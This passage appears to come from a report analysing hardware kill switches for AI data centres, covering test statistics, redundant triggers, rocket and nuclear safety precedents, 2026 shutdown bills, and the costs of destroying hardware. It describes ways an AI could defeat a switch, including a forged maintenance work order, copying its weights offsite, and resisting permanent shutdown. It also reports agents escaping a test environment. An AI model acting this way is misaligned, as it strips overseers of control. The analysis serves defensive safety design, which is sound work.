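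Firing 299 fuses is affordable, but if the actuator destroys a $40,000 accelerator each time, the same test costs about $12 million and the 2,995-unit test about $120 million. Benedict judged tests this large economically prohibitive in many cases, even at lower confidence, since showing 99.9% reliability at 70% confidence takes about 1,200 firings for each type of destructive test. Five firings without a failure are too few to show high reliability, since they support a claim of 99% reliability with only 5% confidence, or of 50% reliability with 97% confidence.

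Testers learn more from each unit if they measure how it fires, not just whether it fires. If six fuses all melt at between 95 and 105 A²s, and the supply can deliver 1,000 A²s, a failure to melt seems very unlikely. Benedict puts the practical minimum for this kind of test at about six samples, but only if the tester assumes a particular statistical distribution. He warns that extending an assumed distribution to rare extremes can be grossly misleading. For example, a fuse with a rare manufacturing defect may behave very differently from the six tested.

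### Design errors and attackers

The formula assumes that the sampled units are typical of the installed ones and that the test conditions match the real ones. Under those assumptions, it covers random faults, such as a bad solder joint in one unit out of 500, but not an error that every unit shares.

Suppose a manufacturer tests 2,995 crowbars with 20 A fuses on a bench supply that can deliver 500 A, and every fuse blows. If the data centre's supply limits its current to 22 A, as in the earlier example, none of the installed fuses will blow. The manufacturer could discover this by firing one crowbar on the real supply, but not by repeating the bench test.

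The statistics are even less useful against an attacker. Random faults occur in a fixed proportion of units, but an attacker looks for a condition in which the switch fails and deliberately creates it. A sequence of commands that disables one trigger probably disables every trigger of that design, so the switch could pass thousands of ordinary tests and still fail in every unit during an attack. Finding such weaknesses requires people who try to defeat the design, as METR did with Anthropic's monitoring, and they can report only the attacks they thought of.

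### Testing the trigger without the actuator

A technician can test most of a crowbar by disconnecting the thyristor's gate, putting a resistor in its place and sending the command to fire. A pulse through the resistor shows that the signal path and sensing chip work. If the technician forgets to reconnect the gate afterward, the test leaves the crowbar disabled.

Some rockets carry detonators that a laser fires through an optical fibre, so that the range can destroy a rocket that goes off course. The Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025), which sets common rules for American test ranges, describes a built-in test that checks the fibre without disconnecting anything, by sending weak laser light down it. A reflector just in front of the explosive returns the light, which shows that the fibre and connectors are intact. The test beam must have no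 more than a hundredth of the power needed to fire the detonator reliably. A crowbar could use a similar check, in which a current too small to fire the thyristor confirms that the gate wire is unbroken.

Frequent partial tests reduce the number of hidden failures. In the earlier example of 10,000 machines, the control wires of about 200 crowbars broke each year. On average, a break goes unnoticed for half the interval between tests, so yearly tests would leave about 100 machines with a dead kill switch at any moment, and weekly tests about two. But partial tests don't cover the thyristor and fuse, so the whole switch can never be more reliable than they are.

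### Voting between triggers

A kill switch can fail to fire in an emergency, or it can fire when nothing is wrong. With a single trigger, reducing one risk usually increases the other, as when adjusting the delay on a crowbar's sensing chip. Combining several triggers can reduce both risks.

Suppose each trigger has a 1% chance of firing falsely during a harmless disturbance and a 5% chance of missing a real emergency. If the triggers are independent, the results are:

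| Triggers needed to fire | False trips per harmless disturbance | Missed shutdowns per real emergency |
|---|---|---|
| A single trigger | 1% | 5% |
| Either of two | 1.99% | 0.25% |
| Both of two | 0.01% | 9.75% |
| Any two of three | 0.03% | 0.73% |

Requiring only one of two triggers nearly doubles the false trips, and requiring both nearly doubles the missed shutdowns. Two-of-three voting improves on the single trigger in both columns. With p as the chance that one trigger fires falsely, the chance that at least two of three do is:

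3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003 = 0.03%

Independence is a strong assumption. Three voltage sensors on one rail are exposed to the same electrical noise, and three AI monitors built on the same model may misclassify the same harmless task. If a tenth of each trigger's false alarms come from a cause that affects all three, that cause alone produces a false trip in 0.1% of disturbances. The total rises to about 0.12%, four times the figure for independent triggers. Triggers that work differently, such as a network monitor, a power meter and a person, are less likely to fail together.

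Voting also doesn't protect against faults downstream of the triggers. If three triggers feed one voting circuit and one thyristor, a fault in either the circuit or the thyristor can still block the shutdown.

### False trips across a fleet

A false-trip rate that seems negligible for one device can be a nuisance in a large data centre. If each protector trips falsely once in 1,000 years of operation, a site with 100,000 of them can expect:

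100,000 ÷ 1,000 = 100 false trips a year

That is about two trips a week. If each trip blows a fuse, the site needs a technician and a supply of cheap parts, but if each one destroys a $40,000 accelerator, the site loses $4 million of hardware a year.

Missed shutdowns add up in the same way. If the site fires all 100,000 protectors in an emergency and each is 99.9% reliable, about 100 accelerators keep running, more than enough to fill one of NVIDIA's 72-GPU racks. At 99% reliability, about 1,000 keep running. A shutdown that has to stop every chip therefore needs a second, independent method, such as an upstream breaker.

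Operators can learn a switch's false-trip rate much more easily than its reliability. By the same statistics as before, 3,000 device-years without a false trip would show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000 device-years. A fleet of 100,000 devices accumulates that much experience in 11 days of normal work, but normal work does not test whether the actuators would fire in an emergency. This difference could distort decisions, because operators pay for repairs after every false trip, while a switch that would fail to fire costs them nothing until they need it. Operators who respond only to the repair bills will tend to make their switches less sensitive.

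### Flight termination systems on rockets

A flight termination system ends the flight of a rocket that could endanger people, usually by shutting down its engines or breaking it apart with explosives. The Range Commanders Council requires that termination be irrevocable once it begins. Like a kill switch, the system may never be used, but it has to work the first time it is needed.

The Range Commanders Council requires flight safety systems to have a predicted reliability of at least 99.9% at 95% confidence. Federal launch rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) set the same figure and required the analysis to allow for storage, transport and handling. Regulators do not consider this figure essential for every rocket. In its *Agency Advisory Circular* (2025), the Federal Aviation Administration asked for comments on planned guidance for flight safety systems of reduced reliability.

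The Council considers the 99.9% reliability requirement met if the system follows its design rules, the components pass their tests and the whole system passes its checks before flight. Testers do not fire the 2,995 complete systems needed to prove that figure directly. For laser-fired detonators, they fire 10% of each production batch, and at least 30 units. A new detonator design also has to pass tests in which 105 units go through vibration, shock, humidity and other stresses before being fired at low, normal and high temperatures. At 95% confidence, 30 successes alone show a reliability of only about 90%, and 105 show only about 97%.

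Much of the remaining assurance comes from safety margins. An explosive charge meant to cut open a fuel tank, for example, has to be able to cut or penetrate at least 1.5 times the thickness of the tank wall. The equivalent for a crowbar circuit would be a power supply that can deliver far more current than it takes to melt the fuse.

A safeguard can also deteriorate with age. A batch of laser-fired detonators starts with a service life of one year, or three if the testers artificially aged the samples. To extend it by one year, they fire five more units from the same batch, and to extend it by three years they fire ten. These spares must have been stored with the flight units or in the same conditions. Samples this small would miss a rare defect but could reveal deterioration that affects most of the batch. A data centre could do the same by keeping spare crowbars from each batch in the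 same room as the installed ones and firing a few every year.

The rules on redundancy also suit a kill switch. No single failure may prevent termination, with a few exceptions such as a shared antenna. Designers normally duplicate the electronics, give each copy its own power source and mount the copies as far apart as they can. The system must work even if the rocket's other systems fail, and range safety staff operate its controls during the launch. Independent reviewers must check any software, and it must not contain hidden features.

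The Council is more tolerant of false trips. It allows a single failure to trigger termination by mistake if this does not endanger people and the rocket's operator formally accepts the risk to the mission. Some rockets carry a computer that can end the flight by itself, using at least two independent sources of tracking data. It does so if both sources are valid and either one shows the rocket breaking its safety limits. This is the either-of-two arrangement in the table above, and it makes sense because a missed trip could kill people on the ground, which is worse than losing a rocket to a false one.

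An AI system's behaviour is harder to judge than a rocket's. Engineers can calculate before launch where a rocket may safely fly, then track it with instruments that its guidance system does not control. Nobody has an equally clear boundary for the behaviour of an AI agent, which might also try to deceive the systems monitoring it. Destroying a stray rocket removes the danger, but an AI model may have copies on other machines. A launch needs protection only for minutes after a fresh round of checks, whereas a data centre's kill switch might go unused for years before it is needed.

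### Weak links in nuclear weapons

Designers of nuclear weapons have an even harder testing problem, because they must prevent an explosion in accidents that nobody can predict in detail. *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* (Donnell, 2011) explains how Sandia National Laboratories, which designs safety systems for American weapons, deals with this problem.

A barrier around the parts needed for a nuclear explosion keeps out electrical energy that could set them off. Switches in the barrier, called strong links, stay locked until they receive a special signal that an accident is extremely unlikely to produce. A severe enough fire would eventually destroy the barrier, so the designers make at least one part that the explosion requires, called a weak link, fail permanently first. By the time stray electricity can get through, the weapon no longer works. In one illustration, the weak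 link is a capacitor that fails at about 150 °C, while the strong link holds until about 590 °C.

Early designers guessed how a weapon would behave in an accident. Donnell reports that they assumed soldered joints would open in a fire, or that a short circuit to ground would leave the weapon harmless. Later tests showed that wiring and circuit boards behaved unpredictably, and that some short circuits led to further, more dangerous faults. Crowbar designers make a similar assumption when they count on a failed thyristor to remain a short circuit.

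The US Department of Energy limits the probability of a premature nuclear explosion to one in a million per accident, and to one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions. The Department of Defense also uses the one-in-a-billion limit. By the formula above, showing one in a million at 95% confidence would take about three million destructive tests without a failure. Donnell concludes that it is impossible to "test-in" safety. The tests would cost too much, some would need facilities that do not exist, and no number of tests could cover every possible accident.

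Sandia relies instead on basic physical properties, such as a melting point, that make a part's failure predictable. It also requires at least three independent safety subsystems, usually two for accidents and one for normal conditions. Using independent barriers reduces the testing needed. If two independent barriers each fail in one accident out of 1,000, both fail in one out of a million, and 2,995 successful tests of each barrier would support the one-in-1,000 figure. Those tests would not show that the barriers are independent; the design has to ensure that. Reviewers inside and outside the design team challenge the designers' case, and technicians destroy samples from the stockpile throughout a weapon's life to check for deterioration.

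A melting fuse resembles a weak link because the current that threatens the circuit also melts the fuse, predictably and without a sensor or software. Most of the destructive chip designs described earlier are less dependable in this respect because they need a sensor and a trigger circuit.

The comparison does not hold for the trigger. A weak link works because the heat of a fire both creates the danger and disables the weapon. Dangerous behaviour by an AI system has no reliable physical effect that could disable the hardware in the same way. Unlike an accident, a hostile AI system could also look for gaps in the design. The American weapons programme sets separate requirements for accidents and for deliberate unauthorised use, and a kill switch for a hostile AI system would have to meet both.

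## The argument for irreversible shutdown as a last resort

Rockets and nuclear weapons carry irreversible safeguards because their designers judged that the danger justified them. The case for giving an AI data centre a similar safeguard rests on an emergency in which every gentler measure has failed. It has six premises:

1. Every software method of stopping the AI system might fail.
2. Engineers can build a hardware shutdown that the system cannot reach.
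3. People will recognise the danger in time, and someone with the authority to fire will be willing to do it.
4. The system still runs only on the hardware that the switch controls.
5. Destroying that hardware achieves something that a breaker locked open does not.
6. The owner and the public can bear the cost of a wrong firing.

If all six premises hold, a site that runs a sufficiently dangerous system should have a way to destroy its own hardware. Even if each premise had an 80% chance of holding given the ones before it, the chance that all six hold would be only 0.8⁶, or about 26%.

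A figure like that does not refute the argument, because a last resort can be worth having even if it would probably fail. Which premise is weak matters more. The switch does not work if the system has already copied itself elsewhere, and even a switch that works perfectly may be a waste of money if a padlock would do the same job.

### Software stops can fail together

Ending a process, revoking credentials, halting a virtual machine and powering off a server often depend on the same administrator accounts and management network, so a single compromise can disable all four. Suppose each method fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all four fail together one time in 10,000. If there is also a 1% chance that an intruder takes over the accounts behind all of them, the chance of complete failure rises to about 1%, a hundred times higher. Adding a fifth software method that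 relies on the same accounts would hardly reduce that chance.

The best evidence against the premise is that OpenAI's staff regained control with software commands in July 2026, even though the agents had administrator rights.

One successful containment is weak evidence, though. By the formula for testing single-use devices, even ten in a row would show with 95% confidence only that software containment fails less than about 26% of the time. They would be even weaker evidence about a system that was trying to stay switched on.

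The premise is only that software might fail, which is hard to deny. But it supports every kind of shutdown that works without software, including reversible ones such as a breaker that someone opens by hand.

### Keeping the switch out of reach

A person can press a button wired to a crowbar, or pull the handle of a breaker, without using a computer. A program cannot send a signal along a wire unless the wire is connected to something the program controls. This is enough to establish the premise for a simple device at a single site.

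Large sites have reasons to make the device more complex. If the nearest authorised person is 20 minutes from the button, a remote trigger avoids that delay, but it also gives an intruder a path to the switch. Motorised breakers, programmable voltage regulators and chips that receive licences over a network all have such paths.

A designer can limit the damage from a hijacked remote link by letting remote messages fire the switch but never disarm it. An intruder could then cause a false shutdown or block a genuine order, but could not disable the on-site button. A false shutdown that trips a breaker loses some work, whereas one forged message to a self-destruct circuit could destroy every chip on the site. A destructive switch therefore needs stricter isolation than a reversible one, which makes it slower to fire in an emergency.

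An AI system could also disable a kill switch through the staff who maintain it. If it can write to the maintenance database, it could issue a work order telling a technician to disconnect a crowbar's gate wire for a routine repair. The switch would no longer work, and nobody would know until the next test. Operators can defend against this by keeping the switch's drawings on paper, requiring two people for any work on it, and inspecting the wiring by eye. These precautions are practical for a few dozen breakers, but much less so for 100,000 accelerators with a destructive circuit inside each one.

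### Recognising the danger and daring to fire

Monitoring sometimes gives enough warning, as OpenAI's alert of 27 June did, but staff still have to act on it. Staff let the test continue after that alert, and they would have been even less likely to trigger a switch that destroyed the computers.

Operators are much less likely to trigger a shutdown that destroys hardware than one that pauses it. Under the earlier rule for acting on an alarm, stopping is worthwhile if it costs less than the possible loss multiplied by the probability that the alarm is real. If the possible loss is $100 billion, a pause that costs $1 million is worthwhile when that probability is above 0.001%. Destroying 100,000 accelerators at $40,000 each costs $4 billion, which requires a probability above 4%. An engineer on a night shift can act on the smaller probability without much agonising, but few people would destroy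 $4 billion of equipment on their own judgement with a 96% chance of being wrong.

A company can reduce this reluctance by deciding in advance who may trigger the kill switch and on what evidence. It can switch off its own computers without a new law. Destroying hardware is more complicated when the company rents it from a cloud provider, because the provider owns the chips and other customers may be using the same site. The provider would have to agree beforehand.

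A government that wants to overrule a company needs legal authority, and several proposals in 2026 would supply it.

### Laws and bills on AI shutdown

The most detailed proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), sponsored by Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican. According to Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), the bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down. PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems* lists five advocacy groups among the bill's supporters, including the Future of Life Institute and ControlAI.

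The bill covers AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at cloud prices. The company must also offer the system to outside users and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Such a company would have to be able to do four things:

- stop the model from processing requests
- end users' access to it
- suspend particular accounts or patterns of use
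- shut the system down

The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. These incidents include an AI system sabotaging a shutdown instruction, hiding its actions from a monitor, or pursuing a goal its developer did not intend. They also include unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage. The response must be proportionate. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company would carry out the order itself, and the government would not get a central switch or direct access to the company's servers.

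The text does not require a hardware switch or an irreversible shutdown, and several of its provisions are hard to reconcile with either. A company under an order must preserve the model's weights and its telemetry, the records of how it ran. Destroying an accelerator would leave the stored weights intact but could erase evidence in the accelerator's memory.

The appeal process also depends on the shutdown being reversible, because winning an appeal would not restore hardware that the order had destroyed. A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary then has five days to decide. The company also has 60 days from the order to petition a federal appeals court.

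The bill would do little to speed up a shutdown. A company has 15 days after learning of an incident to report it, and the Secretary must consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence before issuing an order. The company must then act "as soon as practicable". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, doubts that the government could use such a law immediately against a cyber intrusion. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he also argues that officials are far more likely to misuse the power, and that companies might settle for the legal minimum instead of competing on safety. His doubt about speed is well founded, since OpenAI's agents needed only three days to break into parts of Hugging Face. The risk of misuse is harder to assess before anyone has used the power, though the right of appeal and the duty to report each order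 to Congress are meant to limit misuse.

A draft of the bill is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. This timing does not support the concern, also reported by Reason, that the bill is a hasty reaction to the incident.

It is unclear whether the bill would have covered that incident. Covered incidents must occur outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were in a test. But the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and the agents had left theirs. The agents could keep running while lawyers argued over whether the bill applied.

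Lieu and Moran introduced the bill, H.R. 9917, in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July. It will lapse if Congress has not passed it by 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends.

John Kennedy, a Republican senator, wants to require a kill switch in any advanced AI model sold in the United States. His AI Emergency Button Act would let the companies, not the government, decide when to use the switch, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). On 16 September he asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, which a single objection can block. Rand Paul, another Republican, objected. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, and proposed a committee to study the risks. Kennedy refused because another study could delay action further.

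The day before, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) had described two other Senate proposals, Bernie Sanders's ban on superintelligence and Josh Hawley's safety bill. None of the three had a date for a vote.

California's governor issued an executive order on AI on 18 September, and the state published recommendations two months later. According to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, the recommendations call for a power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and for verified procedures to contain dangerous systems. The governor-elect has promised to work on the recommendations with the legislature from January. On 19 November, three members of the US House published an outline of a SAFE AI Act that includes emergency authority to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger".

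Bureau of AI points out that neither proposal defines the evidence that would justify a shutdown, so officials would have to settle this during a crisis. Vague triggers are a much bigger problem when a wrong decision permanently disables a data centre than when it loses a day's work.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act already requires that people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The Act classifies systems as high-risk mainly by their use, for example in hiring or critical infrastructure, so a powerful general-purpose model does not automatically qualify. A software command can satisfy the article. Suddenly cutting power to a system that controls machinery might violate it, because the machinery might not stop safely.

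| Measure | Who would stop the system | Does it require hardware or irreversible means? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | The company, on a federal order | No; the company must preserve the weights | Introduced in the House |
| AI Emergency Button Act | The company | Kennedy's description leaves the method open | Blocked from fast passage in the Senate |
| California's recommendations | The company, on a state order | Neither appears in Bureau of AI's summary | Not enacted |
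| SAFE AI Act | The company, on a federal order | Neither appears in Bureau of AI's summary | An outline |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The person overseeing the system | No | Enacted, for high-risk systems |

### The suspension of Fable 5

The American government has already had one AI model suspended without any of these laws. In June 2026, Anthropic suspended Fable 5, one of its most capable models, on a government order. Arab48's *مشروع قانون أميركي يقترح "زر قتل" للذكاء الاصطناعي في حالات الطوارئ* (2026) reports Lieu's account that the Commerce Department temporarily restricted Fable and a related model, Mythos, because of their cybersecurity capabilities.

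The case supports part of the third premise. Officials were willing to act because of what a model could do, without waiting for a disaster, and the company complied. They could risk acting early because the order was easy to reverse. Anthropic's weights and hardware were intact, so restoring access required only permission. Destroying accelerators would have deprived the company of equipment that could run any of its other models, while leaving Fable's weights in storage.

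The Fable 5 case is weaker evidence about the emergencies this argument is about. The order dealt with who could use the model, so it did not test whether a company could stop a system that was resisting, or whether officials would have ordered a permanent shutdown as quickly.

### Copies beyond the switch

The largest models are hard to move. If a model's weights take up 2 terabytes, copying them over a 10-gigabit-per-second link takes 27 minutes. Limiting outgoing traffic to 100 megabits per second raises that to 44 hours, which gives a monitor much more time to notice. Running the copy would also take at least ten accelerators with 200 gigabytes of memory each, just to hold the weights. This hardware requirement is the best support for the fourth premise, because an ordinary stolen laptop could not run the model.

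But ten accelerators are not hard to find, because cloud companies rent them by the hour to anyone who can open an account and pay. The developer may also run the model at several sites of its own, and if it has published the weights, other people may have thousands of copies. The House bill treats an AI system's unauthorised access to its own weights as a loss of control, but an order binds only the company and cannot stop a copy on a computer that neither the company nor the government knows about.

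In 2024, Pan and colleagues at Fudan University told AI agents built on two openly available models to create separate running copies of themselves. One model succeeded in 50% of trials and the other in 90%. The agents had access to their own weights and faced no serious security barriers, so the test showed that copying is easy once an agent has the files.

AISI's RepliBench, a set of tests published in 2025, covered more of the steps an escape would require. The models tested could rent computing power and copy weights out of lightly protected systems, but struggled to pass identity checks and set up lasting copies. Both sets of results are old for AI research, and newer models are better at breaking into networks. The failures of 2025 are therefore weak evidence that a system someone might want to destroy in 2027 would be unable to escape.

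A slow response also makes it more likely that a copy of the system has already left the site. If the chance of this is 2% for each day of unnoticed activity, it reaches about 15% after eight days and about 45% after 30. OpenAI took nine days after it began containing its agents to find the last saved version still in service, and that version was on the company's own systems, the easiest place to look.

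Once a copy of an AI system has escaped, the remaining options are much worse. In a 2025 paper for RAND, an American research organisation, Michael Vermeer considered three ways to fight an AI system that had spread around the world. Governments could detonate nuclear weapons at high altitude to damage electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, shut down the internet, or release specialised AI to hunt the rogue system. The first two would do enormous harm to the people they were meant to protect, and none would be certain to work.

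*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, a 2025 paper by Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, describes the capabilities governments would need to build in advance to be able to halt dangerous AI work everywhere. These include tracking where advanced chips are, gathering them in monitored data centres and watching the factories that make them. With the resulting inventory, an operator could check the fourth premise before firing the switch instead of guessing whether it holds.

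Defenders of a switch can reply that a partial shutdown is still useful. A site with 100,000 accelerators could hold up to 10,000 copies of the model above. A single escaped copy on ten rented accelerators would have one ten-thousandth of the site's computing power, so it would do most things far more slowly. Shutting down the main site could therefore give people more time to find the escaped copy, but opening a breaker would give them just as much.

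### Destruction against a locked breaker

If the first four premises hold, the operator has noticed the danger, software has failed, and the system runs only at one site. A technician can then open the main breakers between the batteries and the computers, disable the motors that could close them, and padlock each breaker. Whether destroying the chips would add any protection depends on who might try to turn the power back on.

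If the opponent has only remote access, destroying the hardware adds almost no protection, because the opponent cannot remotely remove a padlock or push a disconnected handle. The AI system can do even less than a remote attacker because it is not running.

An opponent who can deceive the staff is more dangerous, because a technician might receive a convincing message that the emergency is over. The system at the unpowered site cannot send that message, so it would have to come from a copy elsewhere, a program the system set up earlier, or a person who wants the system back. Operators can make the deception harder by doing what industrial crews already do. Several people each put their own padlock on the same breaker, and the power cannot return until all of them have removed their locks.

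Operators could also remove a section of the heavy conductor that feeds each row and store it in another city. Restoring power would then take days and involve enough people that someone might question the order. This provides much of the delay that destruction would, but requires only a truck and some labour.

Destruction has its clearest advantage when an opponent, such as an armed group or a hostile government, controls the site. They can cut a padlock in seconds and replace a missing conductor in days. Replacing 100,000 accelerators could take many months, and export controls might prevent it. But the opponent can also try to find and disarm the destructive circuit, so it has to fire before they arrive or when they tamper with it. Licensed chips, if anyone builds them, would also work against such an opponent without destroying anything.

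Commercial pressure may cause more restarts than deception or force. An idle site loses money every hour, and its owner may persuade itself that the problem is solved. Destroying the hardware would make a restart at that site expensive, but the owner could still load the weights at another site. A company that cannot trust its own later judgement would therefore also have to put the weights out of its reach.

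### A permanent stop and the incentive to resist

Irreversibility could also make the emergency itself more likely. A system that pursues a goal over time loses some progress during a pause, but it loses everything in a permanent stop. Suppose the system makes equal progress each day and discounts later progress by a factor γ per day. A pause of T days then costs it the following fraction of what a permanent stop would cost:

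1 − γᵀ

With a daily discount factor of γ = 0.99, a one-week pause would lose the system 1 − 0.99⁷, or about 7%, of its discounted future progress. If resisting reduced that progress by an expected 20%, the system would accept the pause but resist a permanent stop, which would lose it all future progress.

There is a little evidence that language models respond differently to permanent and temporary shutdown. Palisade Research reported in 2025 that models resisted shutdown more often when their instructions said they would never run again. The wording of the prompt affected their behaviour, but they may have been following patterns in stories about machines that fight for survival rather than calculating the value of their future progress.

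The calculation also holds only if the system believes that the pause will end and that its developers will leave its goal alone. If they plan to retrain it during the pause, a system that cares about its current goal may regard the pause as no better than destruction. A system with a task due tomorrow loses as much from a week's pause as from a permanent stop.

Burning out the chips does not necessarily end an AI system permanently. If its weights survive and it expects someone to load them elsewhere, losing one data centre is only an interruption. The prospect of irreversible shutdown therefore adds most to a system's incentive to resist when the operators also delete the weights. That incentive is still a reason to prefer reversible measures for ordinary shutdowns, which a system will experience many times.

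### When a wrong firing is worth the risk

The sixth premise comes down to a comparison of costs. Assume that the operator already has a reversible way to cut the power and is deciding whether to destroy the chips as well. Five quantities matter:

- n is the chance in a given year that a real emergency requires a shutdown.
- r is the chance that someone undoes the reversible cut before the danger has passed.
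- L is the loss that follows if they do.
- f is the chance in a given year of a false firing.
- C is the extra cost of destroying the hardware compared with only switching it off.

Destruction prevents a loss only when a real emergency happens and someone would have undone the reversible cut, so its expected yearly benefit is n × r × L. The owner pays the extra cost in every firing, real or false, which comes to (f + n) × C a year. Destruction is worthwhile only if:

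n × r × L > (f + n) × C

Nobody has measured these quantities for an AI data centre, so the following values are assumptions. Let a real emergency have a 0.1% chance each year, let people wrongly undo 5% of reversible cuts, and let the false-firing rate be 1% a year. The extra cost is $4 billion, the price of 100,000 accelerators. The loss then has to exceed:

L = (0.01 + 0.001) × $4 billion ÷ (0.001 × 0.05) = $880 billion

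The break-even loss is less than 1% of the world's yearly economic output, so a global catastrophe would easily exceed it, but most other disasters would not. It is 8,800 times the $100 million in economic damage that counts as a covered incident in the House bill. An official could therefore have good grounds for ordering a shutdown that are far from enough to justify destruction.

The table shows how the break-even loss changes with the two quantities operators can influence most. The chance of a real emergency stays at 0.1% a year and the extra cost at $4 billion.

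| False firings per year (f) | Reversible cut undone 1% of the time | 5% of the time | 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $400 billion | $80 billion | $8 billion |
| 0.1% | $800 billion | $160 billion | $16 billion |
| 1% | $4.4 trillion | $880 billion | $88 billion |
| 10% | $40.4 trillion | $8.1 trillion | $808 billion |

The break-even loss is at least C ÷ r, even for a switch that never fires by mistake. That minimum is $80 billion when people undo 5% of reversible cuts. Once false firings outnumber real emergencies, the break-even loss rises almost in proportion to f, the yearly false-firing rate. It is about nine times as high for an automatic trigger with a 10% rate as for one with a 1% rate.

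As the columns show, the case for destroying the chips weakens as the locked breaker becomes more reliable. If an armed group is likely to take over the site, a reversible cut might fail half the time, and destruction becomes worthwhile at a loss of $88 billion. If adding padlocks and removing conductors reduces the chance of failure to 1%, the break-even loss rises to $4.4 trillion.

Several of the earlier doubts raise the break-even loss. If there is a 50% chance that a copy is already running elsewhere and would cause the full loss anyway, destroying the site helps only half the time, and the break-even loss doubles to $1.76 trillion. The extra cost may also exceed the price of the chips because of lost rental income. If each accelerator would have rented for $3 an hour and replacements take six months to arrive, that lost income adds $1.3 billion and raises the break-even loss from $880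 billion to about $1.17 trillion. This estimate excludes losses to hospitals and companies that may depend on the site. Because of such dependence, the House bill tells the Secretary to consider disruption to critical infrastructure and a switch to backup systems.

If each of 100 such sites has a 1% chance per year of a false firing, one mistake a year, on average, would destroy $4 billion of equipment. If each site also has a 0.1% chance per year of a real emergency, there would be ten false firings for every justified one.

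Supporters can answer that human extinction has no price. If L is unlimited, destruction passes the test however small n and r are. But the same reasoning would justify almost any precaution with some chance of preventing extinction, including precautions that conflict, so it is not enough to show that this one deserves the money. At the assumed rates, the destructive switch costs an average of $44 million a year per site, excluding the cost of building and guarding it. The operator could spend that sum on better monitoring, more guards or a search for escaped copies, which would also help in emergencies where the destructive switch would achieve nothing.

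A cheaper kind of irreversibility does much better by the same rule. A crowbar that blows a fuse in each of 1,400 racks might cost $1,000 per rack in parts and labour to undo, or $1.4 million for the whole site. If blown fuses prevented half of the wrongful restarts that would follow an ordinary power cut, the break-even loss would be:

L = 0.011 × $1.4 million ÷ (0.001 × 0.025) ≈ $616 million

This is about 1/1,400 of the figure for destroying the chips. The estimate of one half is too high for an opponent who has spare fuses, and a padlock may prevent as many restarts for less. Operators therefore don't need to destroy any processors to get a shutdown that software cannot reverse.
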